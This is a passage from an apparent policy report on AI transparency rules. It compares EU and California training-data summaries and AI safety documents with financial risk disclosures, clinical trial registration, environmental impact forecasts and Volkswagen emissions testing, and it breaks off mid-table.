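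The structured form also did not make hypotheses clearer. Two coders read each plan and counted its hypotheses, and they agreed on the number for only 13% of structured plans and 15% of loose ones. If two trained readers can't agree on how many claims a document makes, they will have trouble agreeing on whether a particular claim is false.

Bakker and colleagues couldn't establish that the form caused the higher scores, because researchers weren't randomly assigned to a form. More careful researchers may have chosen the stricter form. Bakker and colleagues find this implausible because they think people who didn't care about preregistration wouldn't bother with it at all. The table gives a better reason to think the form itself helped. More careful researchers would presumably also have been more careful about software, but the two groups hardly differed there.

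Other explanations are harder to rule out. The structured plans were entries in a Center for Open Science competition that offered 1,000 prizes of $1,000 to researchers who later published their studies. The Center's staff checked that each entry was complete. The prize or the check could therefore explain part of the higher scores. The coders could see which form they were reading, and some of the paper's authors work at the Center, which designed the structured form. After correction for the number of tests, five of the 29 differences were still statistically significant. One of those five, on blinding, favoured the loose form, probably because of how the coders scored plans that never mentioned blinding.

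The study also covers only what researchers planned, not whether they followed those plans. A psychologist who commits to a rule about missing data gives up some flexibility but is unlikely to be sued over it. A form would probably help less with a company that has more to lose.

### The EU's summary of training content

The EU's AI Act now requires anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market to fill in a structured form and publish it as a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train the model. The summary is meant to help people such as copyright holders enforce their rights, not to show that a model is safe. It is still a good test of whether more demanding forms bring more specific answers, because dozens of developers have answered the same questions.

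The template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) is six pages long. It requires developers to list their public datasets and describe their private, user and synthetic data. If they collected text from the web, they must name the sites and the crawlers (the programs that collected it). They must also explain how they respected copyright opt-outs and what they did to remove illegal content, as WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* describes.

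Other parts of the template require less detail. Slaughter and May's *Just in time EU AI Office publishes template for summarising GPAI training* notes that developers can say less about licensed data. Maynard, in *EU AI Act training transparency*, notes that developers give the size of their data only in broad bands, which limits what readers can learn from any summary.

This duty, like the Act's others for general-purpose models, took effect in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce it. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days later, and Google released Gemini 3 that November. According to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, both companies published only a very brief description of their training data, far less than the template requires.

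For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched in January 2026 for training-content summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none. They found four from smaller developers and a similar but unlabelled document from Microsoft. They scored all five against up to 242 criteria for transparency (how clear and complete the information was) and usefulness (whether people could act on it). The summary for Apertus, a family of models from a Swiss public project, scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness, while Microsoft's document scored 33% and 25%. When asked whether it had trained the model on public data, Microsoft answered that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

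Many more summaries had appeared by the time enforcement began. Blankvoort and Pandit's group at Trinity College Dublin had found 39 by 7 August, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). A later count, in the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, had reached 80, and all six of the large developers had published at least one. The lab had graded 64 of them, including these:

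| Developer and model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pleias, Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus | A | A+ |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |

Only six of the 64 got an A or A+ for transparency, all from European developers much smaller than OpenAI or Google. Every developer had the same template, so its design can't explain why some answers were much better than others. Some of the gap may reflect how much each developer had to report. Bria AI, for example, trained its image model only on licensed data, so it got a good grade while saying relatively little.

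As of August, no developer had named the websites it crawled, although the template explicitly calls for their names. Most had used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but didn't give the version, which a newspaper would need to check whether its articles were included. Anthropic wrote that "some data was collected up to" a certain date, and Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method of filtering illegal content. A reader can't learn from either statement what the company did for a given model.

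Developers have a reason not to name the sites, since answers that are more useful to critics may also do the company more harm. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, and other site owners could use a list of sites to see whether they might have a case.

The grades reflect one team's judgement of what companies disclosed, not of whether it was true. WilmerHale reports that the Commission doesn't plan to audit the content itself either, though it can act on complaints and on alerts from its scientific panel.

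### Is the duty badly specified or just unenforced?

A vague summary could mean that the law asked for too little or that nobody made the company comply. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, separate these problems and add a third, under the heading "three disclosure fallacies". A *specification gap* exists when the required disclosure couldn't achieve its purpose even if every company complied. An *enforcement gap* exists when nobody makes companies comply or checks that their answers are true. An *impact gap* exists when the answers are adequate and true but don't change anyone's behavior.

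Suppose a novelist wants to know whether a company trained a model on one of their books. They can't find out from a description of the company's data sources, even an honest one. Shen and colleagues argue that the novelist needs at least "membership access", which would let them submit the text and get a yes or no. Neither the EU nor California requires this, so stricter enforcement of their rules wouldn't help the novelist.

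California's law on training data, AB 2013, has an even wider specification gap. An early version required a description of the datasets, but legislators reduced this to a "high-level summary" after industry objected. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic closely followed that phrase. Google published one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube. It wrote that its datasets "may include" copyrighted material, which would be true of almost any collection of text.

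US food labels, by contrast, make specific claims that can go unchecked. Any competent laboratory can test whether a carton of juice contains the amount of vitamin C stated on its label. Yet when the Food and Drug Administration took random samples in 1994, it found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later stopped this kind of sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. More detailed labels wouldn't have helped, because the existing ones were already precise enough to be proved wrong.

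The impact gap can remain after the other two gaps are closed. If every model that writes well was trained on copyrighted books, a customer who objects has no good alternative. Companies can also make the answer hard to find, for example by listing thousands of data sources in no useful order.

These distinctions help explain the EU summaries. By January 2026 the template existed but the large developers had ignored it, which looks like an enforcement gap. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, a Tech Policy Press article, reached the same conclusion at the time. The rush of summaries around August is also consistent with an enforcement gap, although the lab may also have become better at finding them.

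Enforcement hasn't yet got every required summary published. In August the lab counted 39 summaries and thought another 20 were missing. In the later count it found 80 and thought another 46 were missing. If each summary covered one model, about two-thirds of the models had a summary in each count. The AI Office is now investigating compliance.

The summaries are vague for more than one reason. The missing list of websites is an enforcement problem, because the template already requires it. The size bands are broad, and a company that ticks the right one has fully complied, so the Commission would have to rewrite that question to get more specific answers.

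Some companies have filed under both laws, which allows a rough comparison of the two forms. Google has published one statement covering all its services in California, but separate summaries for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemma 4 in the EU. The lab still complains that Google groups different models together, but the summaries are more specific than one statement for everything. The stricter form may be the reason, but the penalties also differ. California would probably have to rely on the Unfair Competition Law, which it is also using against OpenAI, whereas the Commission can impose far larger fines.

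Developers did worse when they had only guidelines to follow. Blankvoort and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face. Only 44.2% of models there had a card, and the cards varied widely in structure and content despite established guidance on writing them.

### Have SB 53 and the EU Code changed the cards?

Researchers don't yet know whether more demanding forms bring more specific answers. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index is probably the best available baseline. It predicts that a legal duty to disclose will raise companies' scores from 2026 onward.

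A higher score in the next edition would be hard to interpret. Seven of the 13 companies in the 2025 edition prepared their own reports for the Index, and the Index team prepared the other six from public information. Wan and colleagues report that those six scored about half as much on average. Anthropic was one of the six, so its score could rise a lot if it prepared its own report next time, even without any change to its system cards.

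A better study would apply one rubric, such as STREAM, to cards from before and after each law took effect. It would also need a comparison group, because cards change for other reasons, such as developers adding tests as their models become more dangerous or copying each other's formats. Developers with revenue below SB 53's $500 million threshold could be that group for the law's heavier duties. They aren't a perfect match, since they tend to build less capable models and have smaller safety teams.

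Even a good study of SB 53 might find little change at the largest companies, because OpenAI and Anthropic were already publishing more in 2025 than the summaries the law requires. Any effect would be easier to see at a company that used to publish nothing. The EU Code is much more demanding, but the full Model Reports it requires are confidential. If the Code has made developers' safety arguments more specific, most of the evidence is in files that only the AI Office can compare.

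## What happened when companies had to describe their risks to investors?

US companies wrote far more about their risks once regulators required it, but much of what they added was generic. Investors reacted slightly more strongly when companies wrote more specifically. But specific statements matter in finance largely because shareholders can sue over false ones, audited accounts may later contradict them, and some readers earn money by finding mistakes. Only some of these checks apply to AI safety documents.

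### The duty to list risks

SB 53 and the EU Code are new, but US rules on risk disclosure are decades old. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, required companies to list their main risks when they offered securities for sale. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the SEC turned earlier guidance into a formal rule in 1982 and extended the requirement to annual and quarterly reports in 2005. Each company's annual report, called a 10-K, now has a "Risk Factors" section.

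The SEC has repeatedly told companies to be specific. *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) describes a letter to Eagle Materials, a building-materials company that had warned economic conditions might affect the value of its pension assets. An SEC official called the warning "too broad and generic" and wrote that it wasn't apparent why the risk would be unique to the company.

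The SEC largely uses "specific" to mean particular to one company, and a statement can be specific in that sense without ruling anything out. Suppose the maker of Model M warned that it might lose customers if its chief scientist, whom it named, left for a rival. The warning would be particular to that company, but no later event could show it to be false.

In 2020 the SEC changed the rule to make the disclosures shorter and less generic. The new version, reprinted in the National Law Review, calls for the "material factors" that make an investment "speculative or risky". It discourages listing risks that "could apply generically to any registrant or any offering", and companies that include them anyway must put them at the end of the section. If the discussion exceeds 15 pages, the company must also put a summary of no more than two pages near the front of the report (*17 CFR 229.105(b)*,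 myctrl.tools).

The change weakened the rule in one respect. An earlier National Law Review article explains that the old rule had prohibited generic risks outright, but that many companies included almost everything because they feared lawsuits. The SEC replaced the ban with a request to leave generic risks out and a rule about where to put any that companies still included.

A review on JD Supra found that risk sections continued to grow after the change, in both pages and number of risks. Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate* reports that the average risk section among companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, grew from a little over 12 pages in 2020 to almost 14 in 2024. The rule may still have slowed the growth, since companies also had new risks to warn about, including AI. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's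 *Largest Companies View AI as a Risk Multiplier* (2024) reports that 20% of S&P 500 companies disclosed three or more AI-related risks that year. That figure doesn't show whether an investor could have checked any of those disclosures.

### Longer reports, more boilerplate

*The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) analysed 75,991 annual reports from 1996 to 2013. The median report grew from about 23,000 words to almost 50,000. The paper counted a sentence as boilerplate if it contained a four-word phrase that at least three-quarters of companies had used that year. The amount of boilerplate roughly tripled, while names and numbers became less frequent.

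They then used software to sort the text into 150 topics. Text on risk factors differed sharply from most of the report, as these medians show.

| Measure | Risk factors | Topics other than compliance with SEC and accounting rules |
|---|---|---|
| Names, places, dates and amounts per 1,000 words | 13.8 | 54.1 |
| Informative numbers per 1,000 words | 1.3 | 18.9 |
| Words in boilerplate sentences | 29% | 23% |
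| Words in sentences that reuse a phrase from the company's previous report | 86% | 65% |

The SEC's requirement almost certainly caused much of the growth in risk text. The median amount jumped in 2005, when the requirement took effect. Dyer and colleagues also found almost no such text, before or after the requirement took effect, in 16,038 annual reports from companies outside the US that weren't subject to it.

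*The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* attributes virtually all of the growth in annual reports to three requirements, covering risk factors, internal financial controls and the "fair value" of assets. This seems too strong. The median amounts of text on the three topics rose by about 2,100, 2,200 and 4,300 words, for a total of about 8,600 words, or a third of the increase in the median report. The medians for each topic don't have to sum to the median for the whole report, so this shortfall doesn't disprove the claim. But the rest of the growth may have other causes, because a topic that only some industries discuss could grow a lot without changing its median. Miller (2017), in *Discussion of "the evolution of 10-K textual disclosure"*, also advises readers not to draw strong conclusions from any single finding in the study.

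The most useful result for anyone designing a disclosure rule is that companies with the least volatile share prices added much more text in 2005 than companies with very volatile prices. The volatile companies had already written a good deal about their risks voluntarily. Text from the least volatile companies was also more repetitive and had fewer numbers. If AI developers responded the same way, the developers with the least to report would write most of the extra pages under a new rule.

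The risk sections are still informative. *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings* (Campbell, Chen and colleagues, 2014) found that companies facing greater risk disclosed more risk factors and gave more space to the kinds of risk they faced. Investors also seemed to use the information. A reader can therefore learn about a company's risks from how much it writes about debt or lawsuits, even if no single sentence could be proved wrong.

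### Counting names and numbers

Hope and colleagues wanted to know whether investors benefit when risk factors are more specific. They used software to count seven kinds of item: people, places, organisations, percentages, sums of money, times and dates. They then calculated a score for each company's risk section:

specificity = number of these items / number of words

The total excluded very common words such as "the", though the market results also held when they were included. The average score across 14,865 annual reports was 5.4%. Between 2006 and 2011, companies added roughly 35% more specific items, but the average section grew by 44%, from 4,193 words to 6,051, so the average score fell from 5.57% to 5.22%.

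To test the score, the researchers asked accounting students to rate how specific 95 risk sections were. The students' ratings correlated moderately (0.51) with the software's scores. But the students were rating whether the information could apply to other companies, not whether anyone could show it to be false. These two invented sentences about Model M show the difference. For simplicity, every word is counted.

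| Sentence | Items | Words | Score | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "In March 2027, experts from Oxford and Stanford may help us assess whether Model M could raise biological risk by 5%, 10% or more." | 5 | 24 | 21% | Nothing |
| "Model M never explains how to make nerve agents." | 0 | 9 | 0% | One answer in which it does |

The first sentence scores almost four times the average for a risk section, but because it uses "may" and "could", it would hold whether or not the experts took part and whatever the risk turned out to be. The second sentence scores zero, even though it is easy to refute.

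Hope and colleagues designed the score to find text that applies to one company, so this isn't a flaw in their study, but the score would be a poor way to grade a system card. It can also miss useful detail in financial reports. In its 2010 report, the Tennant Company named steel, rubber, lead and petroleum-based resins as materials whose prices might rise. None of these belongs to the seven categories, and the researchers present the report as an example of low specificity.

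### Did investors benefit?

Hope and colleagues compared each company's score with how far its share price moved, in either direction, in the three days around the filing, after accounting for the wider market. The average movement was about 4%. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with an extra 0.08 percentage points of movement, or about 8 cents on a $100 share that would typically move $4. Companies with higher scores also had slightly higher trading volume.

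Numbers seem to have mattered more than names. When the researchers split the score, the part based on money, percentages, dates and times was clearly related to price movements, while the relationship for people, places and organisations wasn't statistically significant.

More volatile companies might simply write more specifically. The researchers controlled for volatility and many other differences. They also ran a placebo test, comparing each company's 2006 score with its price movements in 2001 to 2004, before the duty existed. They found no significant relationship, which they consider reassuring. But the placebo estimate was 0.0115 with a standard error of about 0.02, which is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the main estimate of 0.0267.

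The study also looked at analysts at Morgan Stanley, who have to give a pessimistic, a central and an optimistic forecast for each share price. If analysts understand a company's risks, their central forecast should tend to be further off when the gap between the other two is wide. This held for companies with the most specific risk sections, but not reliably for those with the least specific. The sample was 627 cases from one bank, and companies that write clearly may be easier to analyse for other reasons.

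Companies that spent more on research and development described their risks less specifically, probably because they had more to hide from competitors. Specificity was related to market reactions only among companies that reported no research spending. AI developers spend heavily on research, so this study gives little reason to expect the same benefit from their documents.

### Why specific statements have force in finance

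Hope and colleagues assume that companies can disclose or withhold specific information, but can't give false information. Lawsuits and audits make this assumption fairly reasonable in finance.

One of their examples of a specific risk section comes from a manufacturer in Portland, Oregon. It wrote that foreign sales were about 41% of its net sales in 2007 and gave the amount it had set aside for contaminated soil at its plant. An auditor could compare both figures with the company's books. If the company had made up the figures, it would have risked a shareholder lawsuit and action by the SEC.

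Even here, the audited figures show an investor only how large the problem is now. The company added that its costs "could exceed this liability", which would be true if they came to slightly more or a hundred times as much, so the prediction still couldn't turn out to be false.

Later figures matter most when a company makes a commitment. Anyone can compare a promise to cut emissions by 30% from their 2020 level by 2030 with the emissions the company later reports, but they can't do this with a general commitment to a sustainable future. In *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives, corporate emissions, and reputation risk* (2024), Bingler, Kraus and colleagues used a language model to find climate commitments in annual reports and judge whether each was specific. They called non-specific commitments "cheap talk". Companies that supported voluntary disclosure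 initiatives tended to have more cheap talk, while companies investors had pressed directly tended to have less. These are only correlations, but they fit the idea that companies write more precisely when someone is likely to follow up.

Many people in finance have a reason to follow up on a company's warnings. A fund manager who notices that a warning doesn't match the company's accounts can sell the shares before others do. Investors also sue over missing details. Hope and colleagues cite a 2015 class action against the furniture retailer Wayfair, which had discussed competition as a risk without naming its competitor Overstock. Filing a lawsuit doesn't establish that a company did anything wrong, but the prospect of being sued gives companies a reason to be specific.

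### How liability also produces generic warnings

The same threat of lawsuits encourages companies to list every risk they can think of. If the share price falls, investors may sue, claiming that the company failed to warn them about the cause. The case could be expensive, whereas adding an unnecessary warning only makes the document slightly longer.

US law adds another incentive. It can protect a company from investor lawsuits over its predictions, such as a sales forecast, if they come with "meaningful cautionary language". Huang, Shen and Zang (2018) point out in *The Unintended Benefit of the Risk Factor Mandate of 2005* that the risk factors companies must disclose to inform investors may count as such language.

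Suppose the maker of Model M forecasts sales of $2 billion and lists 80 things that could go wrong. If sales reach only $1 billion, the company can probably point to one of the 80, and adding an 81st would take almost no effort. The word "meaningful" limits this somewhat, because a judge may decide that a warning any company could have written doesn't qualify. US courts have also sometimes treated a warning that something "may" happen as misleading when it had already happened. So a company can still get into trouble for a vague warning, though mostly over what it already knew.

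Fear of lawsuits seems to make companies write longer reports. In a study the SEC cited in its 2020 rule, Anne Beatty and others found that the word count of risk sections grew by more than 50% between 2006 and 2014, while other sections grew by about 10%. They argued that companies became more likely to disclose unimportant risks as the danger of being sued rose during and after the 2008 financial crisis. According to Bloomberg Government, companies themselves say they disclose too much because they fear being sued.

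Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, has drawn the same conclusion. Bloomberg Law's *SEC’s Atkins Looks to Narrow Company Risk Factor Disclosures* (2026) quotes him as saying that companies could focus on their more distinctive risks if they didn't have to "catalog nearly every conceivable contingency". Foley & Lardner's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026) describes his idea for a shared list of common hazards, such as natural disasters, that companies could refer to instead of repeating. It also describes his idea of protecting companies from some claims that they had failed to disclose the effects of well-publicised events.

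A shared list would shorten the reports, but the remaining warnings could still be impossible to refute. Legal protection deals more directly with the reason companies write generic warnings. Jasmine Wang of the University of Virginia told Bloomberg Government that changes to disclosure and to litigation have to "go hand-in-hand", because otherwise companies would keep using long risk sections as a defence. But too much protection could also remove companies' reason to be accurate.

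### Which of these conditions do AI developers face?

Only California's Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53's ban on false statements by AI developers, whereas ordinary shareholders can sue over false statements to investors. Some developers, including Google and Meta, belong to listed companies, so shareholders might also sue over a false claim in a model card if it affected the share price.

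This liability could encourage the same defensive wording. A developer that writes "we found no evidence of a critical jailbreak" is in less legal danger than one that writes "no such jailbreak exists", and a ban on false statements gives developers no reason to make the stronger claim.

AI safety documents have no equivalent of audited accounts. A company that reports its foreign sales has to report them again the next year, under the same accounting rules and with an auditor checking. When a developer says that its model poses low biological risk, there is no comparable figure a year later to check the claim against. The absence of an attack is weak evidence for the claim, because attacks would be rare even if the risk were several times higher. Outside tests sometimes come closer to such a check, as when SecureBio retested o3 in a different answer format, but nobody has to run them, and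 the results may not be comparable with the developer's own.

Few people earn money by finding mistakes in safety documents. METR and a handful of other groups read them closely, but they don't profit from finding one as a fund manager can. Investors in listed developers could do some of this checking, but only where a mistake was likely to affect profits. An error about how often a chatbot gives medical advice might drive customers away, while one about whether a model could help someone make a pathogen might not affect the share price until after an attack.

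The capability forecasts that the EU Code requires come closest to statements that later events could prove right or wrong. Investors can compare a company's promises with its results because both are published, but an AI developer can leave its forecasts out of its public summary.

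## What happened to detailed technical filings in other fields?

Of four well-known cases from other fields, outsiders had the most success checking Volkswagen's diesel cars, because they could measure the cars themselves. Written detail helped less in the other three. In medicine, a team of academics found that most of the trial reports it checked differed from the researchers' original plans, but the journals published fewer than half of the team's letters pointing this out. Many environmental forecasts were too vague to be proved wrong. Boeing gave its regulator an exact limit for a control system on the 737 MAX and then changed the aircraft, but the public had no document that would have shown the difference.

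### Naming a trial's outcome in advance

If a drug does nothing and researchers measure 20 unrelated things, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look like a real effect by the usual statistical standard. US law and leading medical journals therefore require researchers to preregister many trials, much as psychologists do with their studies. Researchers name the primary outcome, the main measure of whether the treatment works, in a public database such as ClinicalTrials.gov. The database keeps every version of each entry, so readers can see what the researchers changed and when.

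A trial's registry entry is only useful if it is specific. *The ClinicalTrials.gov Results Database* (Zarin, Tse and colleagues, 2011) defined four levels of specificity and applied them to the first primary outcome in each of 100 randomly chosen trials. Its example is a trial of a treatment for anxiety. The 12 weeks in this version are invented.

| Level | What the entry adds | The outcome written at this level | Share of trials |
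|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The subject | Anxiety | 36% |
| 2 | The measuring instrument | Score on the Hamilton Anxiety Rating Scale | 25% |
| 3 | The figure for each patient | Change in Hamilton score between the start and week 12 | 26% |
| 4 | The way of combining patients | Share of patients whose Hamilton score falls by at least 50% by week 12 | 13% |

About one in eight registered outcomes was fully specified, though with a sample of 100 the true share could be from 8% to 21%. Researchers are also supposed to give the time of measurement, and 72% did.

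A level 1 entry leaves researchers a lot of freedom in choosing their analysis. Zarin and colleagues list three anxiety scales and four ways of summarising how much patients changed, which makes 12 possible analyses. If the 12 were independent, a useless treatment would have a 46% chance of appearing to work in at least one. The real chance would be lower, since a patient who improves on one anxiety scale will usually improve on another, but it would still be well above the 5% that readers expect.

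Some researchers think the level 4 choice belongs in a separate statistical plan, which trial teams can write later as long as they don't yet know which patients got which treatment. By that standard, entries at levels 3 and 4 were acceptable, and 39% of trials passed. In the other 61%, researchers didn't specify what figure they would use for each patient. In an AI safety document, "Model M poses low biological risk" would also be a level 1 entry.

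Staff at ClinicalTrials.gov review each entry before posting it, but they have no independent source of data. Zarin and colleagues explain that the staff would catch an average age of 624 years but couldn't know whether 62.4 was right. This is better than checking only that every box is filled in, though confirming that an entry is true still requires access to the trial's records.

The database did make a lot of information public. Zarin and colleagues sampled 150 trials with posted results, and by November 2010, more than a year later, they had found journal articles for only 78 of them. For the other 72, the database may have been the only place where an outsider could see the results.

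### What did the journals do about the differences?

Once researchers have registered an outcome, anyone can compare it with the published article. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) made this comparison for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. It used the protocol written before the trial began if that was public, and the registry entry if not. Two researchers checked each trial, and a senior academic then repeated the work.

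All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a set of reporting guidelines. CONSORT allows researchers to change their outcomes as long as they disclose and explain the change in the article, so the COMPare team counted a disclosed change as correct reporting.

Even so, 58 of the 67 trials had differences that the researchers hadn't declared. The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes, an average of 5.4 per trial, without telling readers that these weren't in the original plan. The team sent the journals a letter about each of the 58 trials.

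| Journal | Trials checked | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 5 | 5 |
| *British Medical Journal* | 3 | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| *Journal of the American Medical Association* (*JAMA*) | 13 | 82% | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* (*NEJM*) | 22 | 96% | 20 | 0 |

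The *British Medical Journal*'s 25% is one outcome out of four, so it is weak evidence about that journal. The journal published both letters as online comments and formally corrected one of the trials. *The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to print the letters it accepted, by which time many doctors would have read the article and stopped thinking about it.

The editors resisted for different reasons. *JAMA*'s editors wrote that inaccuracies in a registry were more a matter for those running it. Both *JAMA*'s and *NEJM*'s editors said they lacked the space to report every planned outcome, although researchers had reported hundreds of unplanned ones. *Annals*' editors objected that advance specification "is not an altar at which to worship". That would be a reasonable objection to a rule against changing outcomes, but CONSORT has no such rule.

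*NEJM* also told the COMPare team that any interested reader could compare the article with the registration and the protocol. This was possible for the 86% of its trials that had a public protocol. But the comparison took the team between one and seven hours per trial, even with practice, and a doctor deciding what to prescribe is very unlikely to do it.

*NEJM*'s editors made a mistake when checking whether a hepatitis C drug trial had reported a planned outcome. The COMPare team had noted that the patient's response four weeks after treatment ended was missing. The editors replied that it was in one of the tables, but that table gave results for the fourth week of treatment. An outsider could settle this from published documents because the researchers had specified the week in which the outcome would be measured.

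The COMPare team deliberately reported only that a difference existed and didn't judge whether it changed a trial's conclusion. *Annals* said it had reviewed the documents for one trial and found nothing that would justify changing the interpretation, and the same could well be true of many of the 58 trials. An unreported secondary outcome doesn't show that a drug is useless, just as a wrong score in a system card needn't show that a model is dangerous.

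The team's work was accurate, as far as anyone has found. It published its scoring sheets, which let researchers and editors contest every decision, and learned of two errors among 756 reported differences. Goldacre and colleagues had refutable plans, a clear method and enough access to apply it, but they had no way to make a journal respond. They couldn't withhold anything the editors needed, and the journals went on publishing trials as before.

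### Environmental forecasts that nobody could test

Since 1970, US government agencies have had to write an environmental impact statement before approving a project likely to have major effects, such as a dam or a highway. These statements contain many forecasts, and the public can usually see the finished projects. The statements should therefore be a good test of whether outsiders can check a long technical document against what later happened.

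In a chapter of Environment Canada's *Audit and Evaluation in Environmental Assessment and Management* (1987), Paul Culhane reports his team's audit of 29 environmental impact statements, which contained 1,105 forecasts. Only 24% of the forecasts included a number, while 65% were purely verbal and 11% said there would be no effect. One forecast gave a numerical probability. Words like "may" or "could" appeared in 29% of the forecasts. Only 14% had none of the weaknesses the team counted, such as a missing unit or an unclear direction of change.

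The team then compared 239 of the forecasts with what had happened, visiting the areas, collecting records and interviewing 120 people.

| Result | Forecasts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Close to what happened, or arguably accurate | 69 | 29% |
| Within the range of a vague forecast | 64 | 27% |
| Not shown to be wrong, for some other reason | 21 | 9% |
| Too high, too low, disputed or otherwise doubtful | 65 | 27% |
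| Clearly wrong, or a harmful effect missed or badly understated | 20 | 8% |

In this table, only 8% of the forecasts had clearly failed and only 29% had clearly succeeded. Most fell in between, many of them because of how their writers had worded them. An agency could therefore truthfully cite the low failure rate, and a critic the low success rate.

The statement for a housing development in St Paul, Minnesota, for example, forecast that the school system "has sufficient capacity to handle additional students". The local school had about 300 pupils, down from almost 600 a few years earlier. Culhane points out that the forecast would have held whether enrolment fell or doubled. Enrolment then levelled off, and the team had to record this as consistent with the forecast.

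By contrast, a statement about another housing development, next to a police firing range in Virginia, included the forecast that there was "no possibility that projectiles would overshoot the range". In April 1983 a group of military police hit several houses and gardens with a few dozen stray bullets. Although the forecast contained no number or protocol, one afternoon's shooting refuted it because it had ruled out any overshoot.

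Numbers were most useful where an agency had promised to stay below a limit and to measure the result. When the Army Corps of Engineers planned to blast rock from a harbour channel near Boston, it promised that vibration at the nearest building onshore would never exceed 0.5 inches per second, and hired a consultant to record each blast. The highest reading was 0.53, which the team rounded down, counting the promise as kept. This was generous but harmless, since a small child jumping on a carpeted floor in the same house had produced 0.52. Anyone who disagreed with the rounding could cite the recorded figure.

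Promises to limit or repair damage were the most accurate forecasts in the audit, averaging 3.28 on its four-point scale, compared with 2.80 for all forecasts. Forecasts about controversial effects were the least accurate, at 2.29. Much of the difference is probably because an agency controls whether it carries out its own promise.

An agency has much less control over what other people do than over what it builds. The US Army Corps of Engineers justified deepening a harbour channel by forecasting that it would let in larger tankers. The channel was as deep as promised, but the number of deep ships fell from between 30 and 50 a year to between 15 and 25 because the power station that had received them closed.

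Missing data made the forecasts hard to check, as did vague wording. The team found adequate numerical data for only 53% of the 239 effects, and had to rely on interviews, documents or a simple yes or no for the rest. It had also looked for evidence on forecasts outside those 239 and found nothing adequate. The gaps were worst for physical and biological effects, which the statements are mainly meant to predict. The responsible agency usually hadn't collected the data either, so it couldn't have known whether its own forecasts were right.

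Ralf Buckley's *Auditing the precision and accuracy of environmental impact predictions in Australia* (1991) reports that of up to 1,000 environmental impact statements produced in Australia between 1974 and 1982, about 3% had monitoring data good enough to test their predictions. The important numerical predictions that Buckley could test had an average accuracy of 44%, which means roughly that the predicted and actual effects differed by more than a factor of two. Predictions were less accurate where the effect turned out worse than predicted (33%) than where it was as predicted or milder (53%).

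A later British audit had better results. *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* covers 865 predictions for 28 projects, of which 488 (56%) could be tested. The auditors judged 79% of those accurate or nearly accurate, but that is 44% of all the predictions, and nobody knows how the untestable ones turned out. The complaint hasn't gone away. In *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, EIANZ, a professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, writes that statements about impacts are often "vague, ambiguous and unverifiable".

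Culhane doesn't think the US system failed. Congress wanted agencies to think about consequences and to expose their plans to public comment, and in Culhane's view the statements helped with both, even when they contained few numbers. The forecast about school places made sense to anyone deciding whether to build the flats. This is a good defence of the statements as an aid to planning, but a much weaker one if a reader wants to rely on a forecast that the harm will be small.

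### Volkswagen's diesels on the road

Car makers must show that each model's exhaust stays below legal limits before they can sell it in the United States. For nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful air pollutants, the limit for the diesels in this case was about 0.043 grams per kilometre. The official test is public: a car sits on rollers in a laboratory while a driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds and instruments measure the exhaust.

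Car testing already meets most of the four conditions. The limit rules out any higher reading, the protocol is published, and the law connects the result to a decision, because a car that fails can't go on sale. Access is also unusually good, since an outsider can buy or hire the same car the public drives without asking the manufacturer.

The researchers who did so weren't looking for fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, commissioned the study after others had measured high emissions from diesel cars on European roads. According to a timeline from West Virginia University's engine research centre, CAFEE (2019), the ICCT expected American diesels to be clean and hoped to use them to show European legislators that low emissions were feasible. The work was also cheap, with an award of about $69,387, as Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016)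 recorded in a conference presentation.

For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted three diesel cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them on five California routes covering highways, cities and hills. They didn't name the makers in the summary of their results. West Virginia University later confirmed in WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) that the two cars with the highest emissions were Volkswagens. The third was a BMW. California's air regulator also ran both Volkswagens through the official test at its own laboratory.

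| Car | Official laboratory test | On the road |
|---|---|---|
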